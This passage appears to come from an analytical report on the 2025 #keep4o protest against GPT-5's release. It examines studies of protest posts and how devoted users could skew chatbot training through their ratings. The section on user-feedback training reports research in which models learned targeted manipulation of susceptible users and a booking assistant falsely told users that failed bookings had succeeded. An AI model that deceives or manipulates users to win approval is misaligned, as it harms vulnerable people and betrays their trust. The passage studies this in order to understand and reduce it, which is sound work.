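Practical and personal losses also overlapped. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* described professionals who woke up to find their custom workflows and document systems broken. They must have been working in ChatGPT itself, since software that called the old models through the API kept running. One Reddit user quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and complained that the change affected their ability to work, so the model's manner was part of their workflow. Wall Street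 Journal journalist Joanna Stern wrote in her newsletter about people who had built elaborate workflows around the old models and had also named their bots.

Post counts cannot show how much each complaint mattered. A Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes accused OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" and described how GPT-4o had helped the poster through anxiety and depression. Some upvoters may have shared the grief, while others may only have been angry that a paid product had changed without warning. Researchers later sorted the protest posts by theme, which shows what people wrote about, but people who post on Reddit or X are a small and unusual part of ChatGPT's users.

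The timing of the remedies doesn't help much either, because Altman announced the switcher repair, the higher limits and GPT-4o's return on the same day. Outsiders therefore couldn't see how the complaints changed after each one. OpenAI could have learned more from its own records, such as the reasons people gave for cancelling and how many selected GPT-4o once it returned, but it published neither that August. Months later, in *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*, it attributed the reversal to "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and who preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It did not say how many gave each reason.

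### Why the protest worked

The posts were public, and the question session put them directly in front of Altman. He had invited questions about a new product and received pleas for the old one, with reporters following along. During the session, his replies moved from "looking into this now" to a firm commitment, so the public pressure probably directly affected at least the timing of the reversal.

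Subscription cancellations may also have influenced the reversal. The headline of Ticong (2025), *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, links the two, and OpenAI could presumably see cancellations as they came in. But nobody outside the company knows how many there were, or whether they rose before Altman made his promise on Friday or only afterwards.

Turley told Heath, however, that people were using ChatGPT more since the release of GPT-5, and Altman said that API revenue had roughly doubled in 48 hours. Neither statement shows that users were happy to lose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, so if one in a thousand had left, a 1% increase elsewhere would have made up for those 700,000 people ten times over. Total usage alone would have given OpenAI little reason to reverse its decision.

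The request was also easy to grant. OpenAI still ran GPT-4o for developers, including the version it had used in ChatGPT, so it did not have to rebuild or retrain anything. Restoring the model did take computing capacity that was in demand elsewhere, since API traffic had about doubled in a day and OpenAI had just promised Plus subscribers more use of GPT-5. Capacity could limit who got a model back. OpenAI had removed GPT-4.5 on the same day, but restored it only for Pro subscribers because, Altman said, "it costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models. Fewer people also seem to have campaigned for GPT-4.5, which may explain part of the difference.

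Turley said that removing GPT-4o "definitely wasn't a cost thing". He said OpenAI had wanted to spare people a confusing menu, and that the vast majority only ever used the default model. He had an obvious interest in this explanation and gave no figures to support it. If it is true, though, OpenAI could give people who wanted GPT-4o their old model back and still achieve almost all of what it had wanted, because most people would never open the menu.

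Subscribers also had more leverage than other users because they could stop paying and switch to competing chatbots from Google and Anthropic, or to other companies' apps, which could offer GPT-4o through the API. By limiting the return to paid plans, OpenAI had to serve fewer people with a second model and gave free users who missed GPT-4o a reason to subscribe. Its promise to watch usage also gave the model's supporters a reason to keep using it and to urge others to do the same.

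## Who campaigned, why, and what they asked for

People who campaigned for GPT-4o wrote most often about their bond with it or the way it talked to them. Many also argued that OpenAI had no right to take the model away in the way it did. Over the following months, campaigners asked for the model about as often as they called on the company to answer for its decisions. OpenAI has published little about these users, so most of the evidence comes from three studies of public posts.

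### Who posted

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) covers the earliest reactions, using 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, 74 in Japanese and 76 in English. More than 90% came from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube comments. Naito searched for terms such as "4o", so the sample could include posts without a campaign hashtag.

Lai collected English posts on X that used #keep4o between 6 and 14 August, and found 1,482 from 381 accounts. Many of the posters were trying to reach OpenAI directly. Of the 598 posts that were replies, 231 went to Altman and 60 to the company's account.

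Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding replies and reposts. They came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Posting jumped in August, rose again several times when OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handled the model, and peaked around the final removal in February.

A few people wrote a large share of these posts. Ten accounts produced 28.1% of the posts in Lai's study, and one of them posted 79 times in nine days, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. Accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each. Both studies report the share of posts that made a given argument, not the share of people who made it. The two shares could differ widely, because the ten busiest accounts in Lai's study wrote 416 posts, more than the 402 that Lai classed as showing a relationship with the model. The percentages therefore describe what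 the campaign published and may not reflect how common each opinion was among its members.

None of the three studies could determine the age or occupation of the people they studied, or whether those people paid for ChatGPT. A little is known about people with AI companions, a group that overlaps with the campaigners. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 of them for *Large Language Lovers*, after the August backlash drew the researchers' attention to the subject. Eleven were women, and seven were between 35 and 44. All 13 had volunteered to talk about a relationship with a chatbot, so they don't represent people who wanted GPT-4o back for their work.

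### How much of it was attachment

Naito counted a post as expressing attachment if it described the model as something like a person, such as a trusted partner, or reacted emotionally to the loss of its personality. Technical complaints and passing jokes did not count. By this definition, 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78.4%) expressed attachment, compared with 29 of the 76 English posts (38.2%).

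Naito reports an odds ratio of 5.88, meaning the odds that a post expressed attachment were almost six times as high in Japanese as in English. Among the Japanese posts, 58 expressed attachment and 16 did not (odds of about 3.6 to 1), compared with 29 and 47 among the English posts (about 0.6 to 1). With so few posts, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 to 12.1, but even 2.9 is a considerable difference.

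To explain this difference, Naito draws on a theory from cultural psychology that people in East Asian cultures tend to see themselves through their relationships, while people in Western cultures tend to see themselves as independent individuals. Japanese users would then be more likely to describe a lost relationship, and English-speaking users to protest or make jokes. This is possible, but the study did not measure how users saw themselves. It compared two languages, and people who discuss AI on X in Japanese may also differ from those who do so in English in their age, how they use ChatGPT, or what they consider normal to say in public.

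The way the posts were sorted may also explain part of the gap. Almost a third of the English posts went into a catch-all category, which held many memes and in-jokes. Without that category in either language, attachment rises to 56% of the English posts and 91% of the Japanese ones, a smaller gap in relative terms. Naito also put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, which probably raised the Japanese figure more than the English one, because posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese.

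The second coder was an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking. Naito reports that it agreed with the human coder at a kappa of 0.82, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. But the two disagreed on 18% of the posts, which with these categories gives a kappa of about 0.70. Naito may have mistakenly reported the plain rate of agreement, 82%, as kappa. A kappa of 0.70 is still respectable, and the error does not affect the difference between the languages.

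In Lai's study, two people read every post. They found relational attachment in about 27% of the posts and reliance on the model as a tool, which Lai calls "instrumental dependency", in about 13%. About 6% contained both. The second category covers more than practical use. Most of the 13% comes from 143 posts coded as "personal relevance", in which people said the model made them feel confident, valued or understood. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were about productivity.

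The 27% could also have been higher. The coders' most common label, applied to 489 posts, was for people who treated the model as more than a tool and expected it to understand their feelings. Lai counted only 402 posts as relational attachment, so some of the 489 must have been left out. If all of them had been included, the share would have been at least a third.

Wu looked more narrowly at whether a post gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to its removal. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to interpret, 22,879 gave one. Each could count towards two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

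| Reason | Share of posts that gave any reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing bond | 36.7% |
| The way GPT-4o talked and answered | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Value to society, including accessibility and ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a history of working together | 11.4% |

The order of the top two reasons is uncertain. Wu's rules put warmth under "trust" when the writer described a bond and under "the way GPT-4o talked" when the writer just enjoyed the tone, and in a short post it is often hard to tell which the writer meant. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts. To check the results, five AI models and one person sorted a sample of 200 posts again. The person's agreement with the majority of the models, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.52 for personal help to 0.80 for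 the lack of a replacement. Different readers can therefore recognise the reasons, but a difference of a few percentage points between two reasons means little. Wu, an independent researcher, describes this check as unfinished in the preprint.

Depending on the study, the share of posts about attachment is 78%, 38%, 27% or 37%. It falls to 15% if one counts the posts about trust in Wu's study as a share of all the posts that could be interpreted. The studies used different definitions and totals, so these figures can't show whether attachment grew or faded over time. Attachment was too common for the protest to have been just an argument about software, but most posts in the larger studies didn't mention attachment.

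### What people used GPT-4o for

Some Reddit users who supported GPT-5 dismissed the protesters as people who only used the chatbot to chat and did no "real work", according to Heidelberg University's article. By real work, these critics mostly meant coding, which GPT-5 was supposed to do better.

Many protesters, however, used GPT-4o for work. One person quoted by Lai wrote, "I used the 4o model as my partner in my creative business", and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Such users had learned the model's quirks, worked out prompts that suited it and built routines around the kind of text it produced, so switching even to a better model meant starting again. Others complained that GPT-5 was less creative, or that it was unpleasant to work with. One person wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", and added that many smart people are unpleasant too.

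A neurodivergent user on Reddit made a different practical argument. People whose way of relating to the world doesn't fit the usual norms spend much of their lives adjusting to others. This user valued GPT-4o as "a space that adapts to your brain, not the other way around", and found it a relief to be understood "without simplifying". The user was describing something close to an accessibility aid. If an aid works because it fits one person, a replacement that is better on average may not fit that person as well.

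People with depression or anxiety similarly described the model as something that calmed them when they needed it. A user of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu valued GPT-4o because it could answer at any moment, while even friends who cared got tired and had to sleep and work. GPT-5 was also available at any hour, but this user missed answers that felt sympathetic as well.

It is unknown how common such arguments were. Wu put accessibility in the category of value to society, along with equality, AI rights and the future of human relationships with AI. But a disabled person's post about getting help with a health problem could be counted under personal help instead. None of the three studies gives separate figures for disabled or neurodivergent users, and many of these users presumably never mentioned being disabled or neurodivergent in a post.

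Practical and personal losses often came together in Wu's data. Of the posts that mentioned personal help or a shared history, 63% also mentioned trust or a bond.

### From a lost choice to a claim of rights

One person in Lai's collection wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and called this a basic right. Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. Both complaints are about losing a choice, so they don't depend on GPT-4o being a better model.

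Lai suspected that this sense of lost choice helped turn many private disappointments into a common protest. If so, posts about losing a choice should mention rights more often than other posts. To test this, Lai used a computer to search every post for two lists of phrases, one about lost choice, such as "no option" and "forced", and one about rights, such as "consent" and "user control".

Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts with a phrase about lost choice and in 14.9% of the posts without one. People who wrote about losing a choice were thus almost twice as likely to mention rights (risk ratio 1.85, plausible range 1.28 to 2.68). They were not clearly more likely to write about grief or betrayal. For the more explicit phrases about lost choice, the risk ratio for grief or betrayal was 1.12, and its plausible range included 1, which would mean no difference.

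The result fits psychological reactance, the theory that people try to win back their freedom when they feel someone is restricting it. But it doesn't show that losing the choice caused the talk of rights, because people who already think of software in terms of consumer rights are more likely to call an update "forced".

The word lists were also crude. Lai checked them against the judgement of the two human coders, and the published error rates imply that the coders saw a lost choice in about 45% of the posts. The lost-choice list matched only about 83 posts, under 6% of the total. Hundreds of posts that made that complaint in other words therefore ended up in the comparison group, which may have made the link look weaker than it is. Lai kept the two lists separate, but the paper's examples include "removed without consent" as a phrase about lost choice and "consent" as a word about rights.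 A single phrase may therefore have put some posts in both categories, which could have made the link look stronger.

Lai also graded the phrases by strength.

| Language about lost choice | Posts | Share with rights language |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| Explicit, such as "can't choose" | 41 | 14.6% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% |

This result is weak evidence that people began to demand rights at the point where they felt coerced. The 51.6% share is only 16 of 31 posts, and it would have been 35% if five of those 16 had been worded differently. The calculation also treats each post as if it came from a different person, but a few prolific accounts could have written several of the 16. Nor is there a gradual rise to support the pattern, since the 41 explicit posts mentioned rights no more often than the rest. Lai calls the result suggestive, which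 seems right. A larger sample, preferably with one post per person, is needed to find out whether the jump is real.

### What they wanted OpenAI to do

Wu separately sorted the posts by the demands they contained. Of the interpretable posts, 27,560 (48%) contained at least one demand, and again a post could contain several.

| Demand | Share of posts that made any demand |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain itself, respond or take responsibility | 46.3% |
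| Access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| An end to changes in how the model behaved | 20.8% |
| More control for users over models and changes | 19.8% |
| An end to portrayals of users as addicted or deluded | 12.9% |
| Respect for the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12.2% |
| Fair notice and an adequate replacement | 11.6% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 3.5% |
| Refunds or other compensation | 1.1% |

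Access to GPT-4o was almost certainly the most widely shared demand, although Wu counted 15,947 posts that demanded something else without asking for access, about three times as many as asked only for access. Wu ignored hashtags when classifying posts, and every one of these posts carried #keep4o. A person who wrote "OpenAI owes us an explanation #keep4o" had asked for the model, but Wu counted only the demand for an explanation. The counts are therefore weak evidence that most campaigners cared more about how OpenAI governs its models than about getting one of them back. The figures for other demands are better read as what people wanted in addition to access.

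The leading category is also broad. It includes requests for an apology or more openness, as well as criticism that only asserts a duty, such as that OpenAI should have warned people, and may not ask the company to do anything now. Wu has not yet tested how reliably GPT-4o mini sorted the demands, as opposed to the reasons, so these figures deserve more caution than those in the earlier table.

Some demands concern events after August. In September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. People who valued GPT-4o for those conversations lost part of what they had just won back. In posts that opposed such interventions, the most common reason was that the other models were not adequate replacements, and the second most common was GPT-4o's way of talking.

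Posts demanding an end to stigma gave more personal reasons, and 38% of them mentioned the writer's trust in the model or bond with it. Altman had said in an interview on 8 August that some users wanted a "yes man", and commenters on Reddit called the protesters lonely and unloved. Anyone who explained publicly why they missed GPT-4o risked being told that their reasons showed something was wrong with them. This may have led some people to argue about consumer rights instead, which are easier to defend in front of strangers. Wu's study can't test this, because it records only what people wrote, not why they wrote it.

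Few people asked for money. Over eight months, 311 posts contained requests for refunds or other compensation, while 976 contained demands for lasting preservation, including calls for open weights. Most of the campaign was about what OpenAI would do with the model next, which a refund would not have changed.

### Why they protested instead of leaving

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers can leave or complain, which he called exit and voice, and that loyalty affects which they choose. Lai cites later research finding that users of online platforms are more likely to protest together when they would lose a lot by leaving and have few effective ways to complain individually.

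Leaving ChatGPT was hard for people who had built their work around it or had months of conversations there. Lai thinks that many campaigners also had a deeper reason to stay. One of them had named the model Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A user could take a character to another company by bringing along its instructions and old conversations, but if Rui is GPT-4o itself, another service can offer only an imitation. In that case only OpenAI could bring him back, so the only useful thing to do was to pressure OpenAI.

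This would explain why Lai found few stories of people moving elsewhere. Similarly, Wu found that only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. But both looked for people who used #keep4o, and someone who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to keep using the hashtag. It would still have been full of people who could not imagine leaving, even if half of GPT-4o's admirers had left in August.

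Studies of other communities did find people who left. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts on the loss of AI companions. Many posters thought of their companion as separate from the company's software. They saved chat logs and descriptions of its personality and used them to move its "essence" to a new service. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid" (a companion app). Another had managed to "reincarnate" a companion on Google's Gemini, but only partially. Lee and colleagues also found people who moved companions to other platforms or wrote instructions to restore the old behaviour after an update.

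Opinions differed even within one community. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, found that 16.7% of the discussion concerned model updates and loss. One grieving member knew that others had successfully moved their companions from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but thought moving their own would be "almost impossible."

So Lai's explanation probably holds for the people who stayed in the campaign, but it is less convincing for everyone who lost GPT-4o. Some people may also have started to believe their companion was bound to the model only after they tried to move it and failed. A user quoted in the Heidelberg article tried GPT-5 and had lost the wish to talk by the third exchange. Someone who says "he's not Rui" after an experience like that is describing how the replacement felt more than offering a theory about what Rui is.

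People could also combine exit and voice by cancelling a subscription and announcing it under the hashtag, or by threatening to cancel unless OpenAI gave in. Wu did not count such announcements as demands unless the poster also asked for something, so the study provides little evidence of how often people used the threat of leaving to strengthen a complaint.

OpenAI's reversal in August may have kept the protest going. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who believed a loss could be undone kept trying to fix it, while those who thought it final were more likely to look back on it and move on. Most of the posts they studied came from a forum for Character.AI, another companion service, so the pattern may not apply exactly to GPT-4o users. But GPT-4o's supporters had seen OpenAI restore the model within days, and had good reason to think it could happen again.

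### What the posts can say about everyone else

The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study amount to about nine for every million of ChatGPT's weekly users in August 2025. The number of people attached to GPT-4o was probably higher, since most people who miss a product never post about it, and those who do may use another platform or leave out the hashtag. Even if it were a hundred times as high, it would be only about 0.09% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

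The mix of reasons among users who didn't post could also be quite different. Grief gives people a strong motive to post repeatedly, while a copywriter who was annoyed by GPT-5 may have complained once or switched to another chatbot. People also write public posts for an audience, as Lai notes, so they may express grief and anger more dramatically than in private. These effects probably make attachment look more common than it was among all the people who preferred GPT-4o. Embarrassment has the opposite effect, because some people with a strong attachment would never admit to it under their own name. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

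Posts are better evidence of what kinds of harm a removal can do than of how common that harm is. The neurodivergent user's argument is worth considering however many people share it, and OpenAI could not have learned about it from a benchmark. Finding out how many people a removal harms in this way would take a survey of randomly chosen ChatGPT users or OpenAI's own usage records.

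## How a small, devoted group can count for more than its numbers

The accounts that posted under #keep4o were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but people can also influence a model without posting anything, by rating its answers more often than others do. If a developer trains on ratings and counts each one equally, someone who rates fifty answers has fifty times the influence of someone who rates one. People who are attached to a model presumably talk with it a lot, which gives them many chances to rate its answers. They can change the training data without meaning to and without knowing about one another.

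### Counting ratings instead of people

Suppose a share *a* of users is devoted to a model and rates *r* times as often as everyone else. Their share of all ratings, *s*, is

s = ar / (ar + 1 − a)

If one user in 1,000 is devoted and rates 50 times as often as the others, that user supplies 50 of every 1,049 ratings, so *s* is about 4.8%.

Suppose devoted users always pick the warmer of two answers, and other users pick it in a share *q* of their ratings. The warmer answer then gets *s* + (1 − *s*)*q* of all ratings. If *q* is 48%, the other users narrowly prefer the plainer answer, but the devoted users raise the warmer one's total to about 50.5%. The reward model then learns to favor the warmer answer, even though the other 999 users in 1,000, taken together, preferred the plainer one. If *q* is 45%, the warmer answer gets only 47.6%, and the plainer one still wins.

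The preference flips when s + (1 − s)q is more than 0.5. Subtracting *q* from both sides gives s(1 − q) > 0.5 − q, and therefore

s > (0.5 − q) / (1 − q)

If ordinary users give 480 of their 1,000 ratings to the warmer answer and 520 to the plainer one, devoted users need more than 40 ratings to put the warmer answer ahead, so their 50 are enough. If only 45% of ordinary users' ratings went to the warmer answer, the gap would be 100 ratings, and 50 would not be enough.

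| Ordinary ratings for the warmer answer | Share of all ratings the group needs | Times as often it must rate, if 0.1% of users | Times as often it must rate, if 1% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 3.8% | 40 | 4 |
| 45% | 9.1% | 100 | 10 |
| 40% | 16.7% | 200 | 20 |
| 30% | 28.6% | 400 | 40 |

All these inputs are assumptions, not OpenAI data. A factor of 50 is conceivable for side-by-side choices, since someone who sends 100 messages a day will probably see about 50 times as many of them as someone who sends two. Public posting was less lopsided, with the ten busiest accounts in Lai's collection of #keep4o posts writing, on average, about 14 times as much as the other accounts. If one user in 1,000 were devoted and gave 14 times as many ratings as each other user, devoted users would supply 1.4% of all ratings and could flip a preference only if it was already closer than 49.3% to 50.7%.

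Devoted users also have to agree with one another. If they pick the warmer answer only 80% of the time, that answer's total in the 48% case is 49.5%, so it still loses. A small group can therefore decide close contests but not others, unless its members rate answers far more often than seems likely.

A group that loses the vote can still change the model, because its ratings narrow the gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose a chatbot starts out writing both answers equally often and gets the same strong training as in the earlier business-plan example (a β of 0.1). If only ordinary users vote and 45% of them prefer the warmer answer, the trained chatbot writes that answer about 12% of the time. Including the devoted users' ratings raises this to about 28%, even though the plainer answer still wins the vote.

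Even without a devoted group, a developer has difficulty satisfying users who are almost evenly split. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes the choice when 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while one that gives each answer as often as people prefer it leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. The standard formula for learning from such choices doesn't solve this problem because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, it treats all raters as if they shared one underlying preference. It therefore can't distinguish two groups with opposite tastes from one undecided group.

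### What real users' ratings did to a chatbot

Meta has published two detailed accounts of training on its own users' reactions. The earlier one, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), describes training on the hearts that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. Hearts were concentrated in areas such as personal writing, recommendations and "AI bonding", and people often gave them at the end of a conversation.

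The researchers assembled a million examples and raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%, so that a reward model would have enough of them to learn from. Everything the model learned about what people love therefore came from people who give hearts, in the kinds of conversation where they do so. Raising the share doesn't by itself make one kind of hearted reply score higher than another.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight for predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Most visibly, the chatbot's tone became more positive and "bubbly". Its scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.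 When the researchers pushed too hard for hearts, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

If about 0.1% of replies received a heart at first, a 28% increase raises that to only about one reply in 780. But everyone given that version got the new tone, including people who had never sent a heart, and the increase can't show whether those people liked it.

Han and colleagues chose hearts because hearts were linked to whether new users came back. When the share of replies that a new user gave a heart on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. They controlled for how many prompts the person sent that day, but people who take to a chatbot quickly may be more likely both to send hearts and to come back. The link makes hearts a useful predictor of who will return, but it is weaker evidence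 that a model that gets more hearts will make people return.

The later account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious about ratings. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's team found that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups could learn flattery. The share of positive ratings also differed between, for example, romantic role-play and requests for images, so a reward model could score well by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the reply. The team considered models of user reactions unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. It used these models only to help rank candidate replies for another training stage, and made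 trained annotators' preferences the main reward.

Heavy users can affect training even if nobody counts their ratings, because their conversations become prompts for training the model. Meta's team once looked for difficult prompts by choosing those whose replies had the lowest average scores. Long conversations scored low for reasons mostly unrelated to difficulty, so the rule selected romantic and role-play prompts four times as often as it should have. The team changed the rule after noticing the problem.

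A chatbot can also pick up a style from old conversations. Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so using emoji could not raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied earlier replies in the conversations it practised on and training amplified the habit. If devoted users have the longest conversations, a developer who samples from all messages may pass on much of the old model's style through those conversations.

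### When a model can tell its users apart

So far the chatbot has had one manner for everyone, so devoted users had to outweigh the rest to change it. A model that can recognise devoted users could be warm with them and plain with others. It would then get good ratings from both groups, even if there were few devoted users.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) showed how badly training on user feedback can go, before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model answered the users, a language model playing the users rated the answers, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the best and worst conversations.

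In one set of therapy-like conversations, simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs again. Some were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on it. The others were described as independent and rewarded sound advice. When every user was gameable, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage the harmful behaviour, despite its earlier safety training.

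The more important result came when only 2% of users were gameable. The model learned to encourage those users and continued to give the other 98% appropriate advice. It distinguished them by clues in their backgrounds, even when those clues did not indicate gullibility. All the feedback from users who looked gameable to the model came from gameable users, so the majority's feedback did not outweigh it.

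This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but sometimes produced a subtler problem. A booking assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. After filtering, it stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking.

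The study used simulated users, and real users don't come with a written description of their character. Williams and colleagues argue that their simulated feedback is realistic for at least some minorities of users, which is all the 2% result requires. They found similar behaviour in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. These results are evidence that training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show that it did so in GPT-4o. However, ChatGPT's memory supplies the kind of personal detail a model would need to tell susceptible users from others.

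Later work has addressed parts of the problem. The Meta experiments tested real feedback on real users, though the main results are averages across all users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) is more theoretical and sets out conditions under which a bias in preference data skews the reward and then changes the model's behaviour. It also studies ways to detect and reduce the effect.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* proposes a reward model that adapts to each user, so that when users are split 51% to 49%, both groups can have the answer they prefer. This would suit many people who missed GPT-4o, since they could have a warm chatbot without imposing it on anyone else. But the system would also learn what vulnerable people reward. Whether personalisation helps or harms them depends on whether anything besides their approval limits what the model may do.

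### How large a coordinated group must be

Attached users may vote alike simply because they like the same things. Computer scientists have also studied algorithmic collective action, in which a group agrees on what to do with its data. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the examples of getting a streaming service to play underrepresented musicians more often and raising prices on ride-hailing platforms.

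*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) provides the basic model. A group that makes up a share α of the population changes its data according to a common plan, and a company trains a model on that data mixed with everyone else's. The "critical mass" is the smallest α at which the group can reach its goal.

In Hardt and colleagues' main experiment, the company's model assigned skill labels to almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. The group wanted the model to connect a rare marker in the text with a skill the group had chosen. Altering fewer than 100 résumés, about a third of one percent, was enough for near-perfect success. If members could change the text but not the skill labels, they needed to alter a few hundred. The researchers conclude from this and their theory that "exceedingly small" groups can have significant control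 over a platform's algorithm.

That conclusion depends on the rarity of the marker. In the simplest version of the model, where the company learns perfectly from its data and the group uses a single pattern, the group succeeds if

α / (1 − α) > ξ × Δ

Here ξ is the share of everyone else's data that contains the pattern, and Δ is the margin by which that data favours a different answer. The less often others use the pattern, the smaller the group can be. If the pattern occurs in one of every 10,000 other examples, a group of about 0.01% can outweigh those examples, even if they all favour a different answer.

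The choice between a warm answer and a plain one comes up everywhere, so ξ is 1, which gives the flip condition again with *s* in place of α. If ordinary users prefer the plain answer by 52% to 48%, Δ is 0.04, and the group needs 3.8% of the data. Teaching a model a general manner is therefore much harder than teaching it to react to a rare marker, and the result with 100 résumés doesn't mean that 100 devoted users could make ChatGPT warmer for everyone.

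Devoted users might have more success in a part of ChatGPT that others rarely use. Suppose that conversations with a companion persona receive 2% of ordinary users' ratings but half of devoted users' ratings. In the example with one devoted user in 1,000, that user gives 25 ratings to companion conversations, and the other 999 users together give about 20. The devoted group then supplies 56% of these ratings and could outvote everyone else. These numbers are also invented, but Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in areas such as AI bonding, which suggests that ratings can be this uneven.

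*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) showed that when a group plans its actions, its success depends on its number of members as well as its share of the population, because members who pool their data can better estimate which plan will work. A group that makes up 0.1% of users has 1,000 members on a platform with a million users and 700,000 on one with 700 million. Larger platforms may therefore be more vulnerable to such groups, although members still have to find one another and agree on a plan.

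Poor coordination can cancel out the advantage of size. In Karan's experiments in *Sync or Sink* (2025), noise, meaning mistakes in carrying out the plan, reduced a group's success in some cases from 100% to just under 60%. A group twice as large but with four times as much noise did worse than the smaller one. Other groups can also interfere. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested language classifiers and recommendation systems and found cases where a group that succeeded almost every time on its own succeeded only about 25% of the time when a second group was active.

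Both problems would probably affect a campaign such as Keep4o, whose members wrote in 38 languages and wanted different things. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* that real collective action has usually been split among several groups, while most of the theory deals with one. Their framework covers several groups but, like much of this research, concerns classifiers that sort data into categories, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to chatbots.

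Users who rate honestly can skew feedback without planning to. Someone who likes warm answers and picks them whenever ChatGPT offers a choice gives OpenAI accurate information about their own taste, but the overall picture is distorted if the company treats the number of ratings as the number of people. Some users also give misleading feedback on purpose, and developers cannot always distinguish it from sincere ratings.

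### What reduces the group's influence

The simplest defence would be to cap the number of ratings counted from each user. If the developer counted at most five from each devoted user and still one from each ordinary user, the group's share in the main example would fall from 4.8% to 0.5%. The group could then flip a preference only if ordinary users were split more closely than 49.75% to 50.25%. A related rule for Meta's social chatbots limited any one character to 3% of the conversations selected for training, but a user who talked with many characters could still contribute a lot. OpenAI mentions neither kind of cap in its two posts about the April 2025 update.

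A developer can also weight the data. Nie and colleagues matched their training sample to chosen proportions by region, language, conversation length and what people wanted from the chatbot. Giving every user equal weight would go further, reducing the devoted group's weight to its exact share of the population, 0.1%. But some weighting methods could increase the group's influence. Statisticians sometimes estimate how reliable each rater is and give more weight to consistent raters, which would favor devoted users who always choose the warmer answer.

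Equal weight is not obviously fair either. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that averaging and majority voting suppress minorities. A person with unusual preferences about formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. The paper draws on Arrow's theorem, an economics result that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, but a developer who combines conflicting preferences still has to decide whose will count for more. For the neurodivergent user who valued how GPT-4o adapted, rating responses often might be the only way to show up in the data at all.

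People who opt out of having their conversations used for training aren't counted. If half the devoted users opted out and nobody else did, the group's share would fall to about 2.4%, too little to flip a 48% preference. If ordinary users opted out at the same rate, its share wouldn't change. It's hard to guess which is closer to the truth. Attached users have more intimate conversations to protect, but they may also want the company to learn from those conversations.

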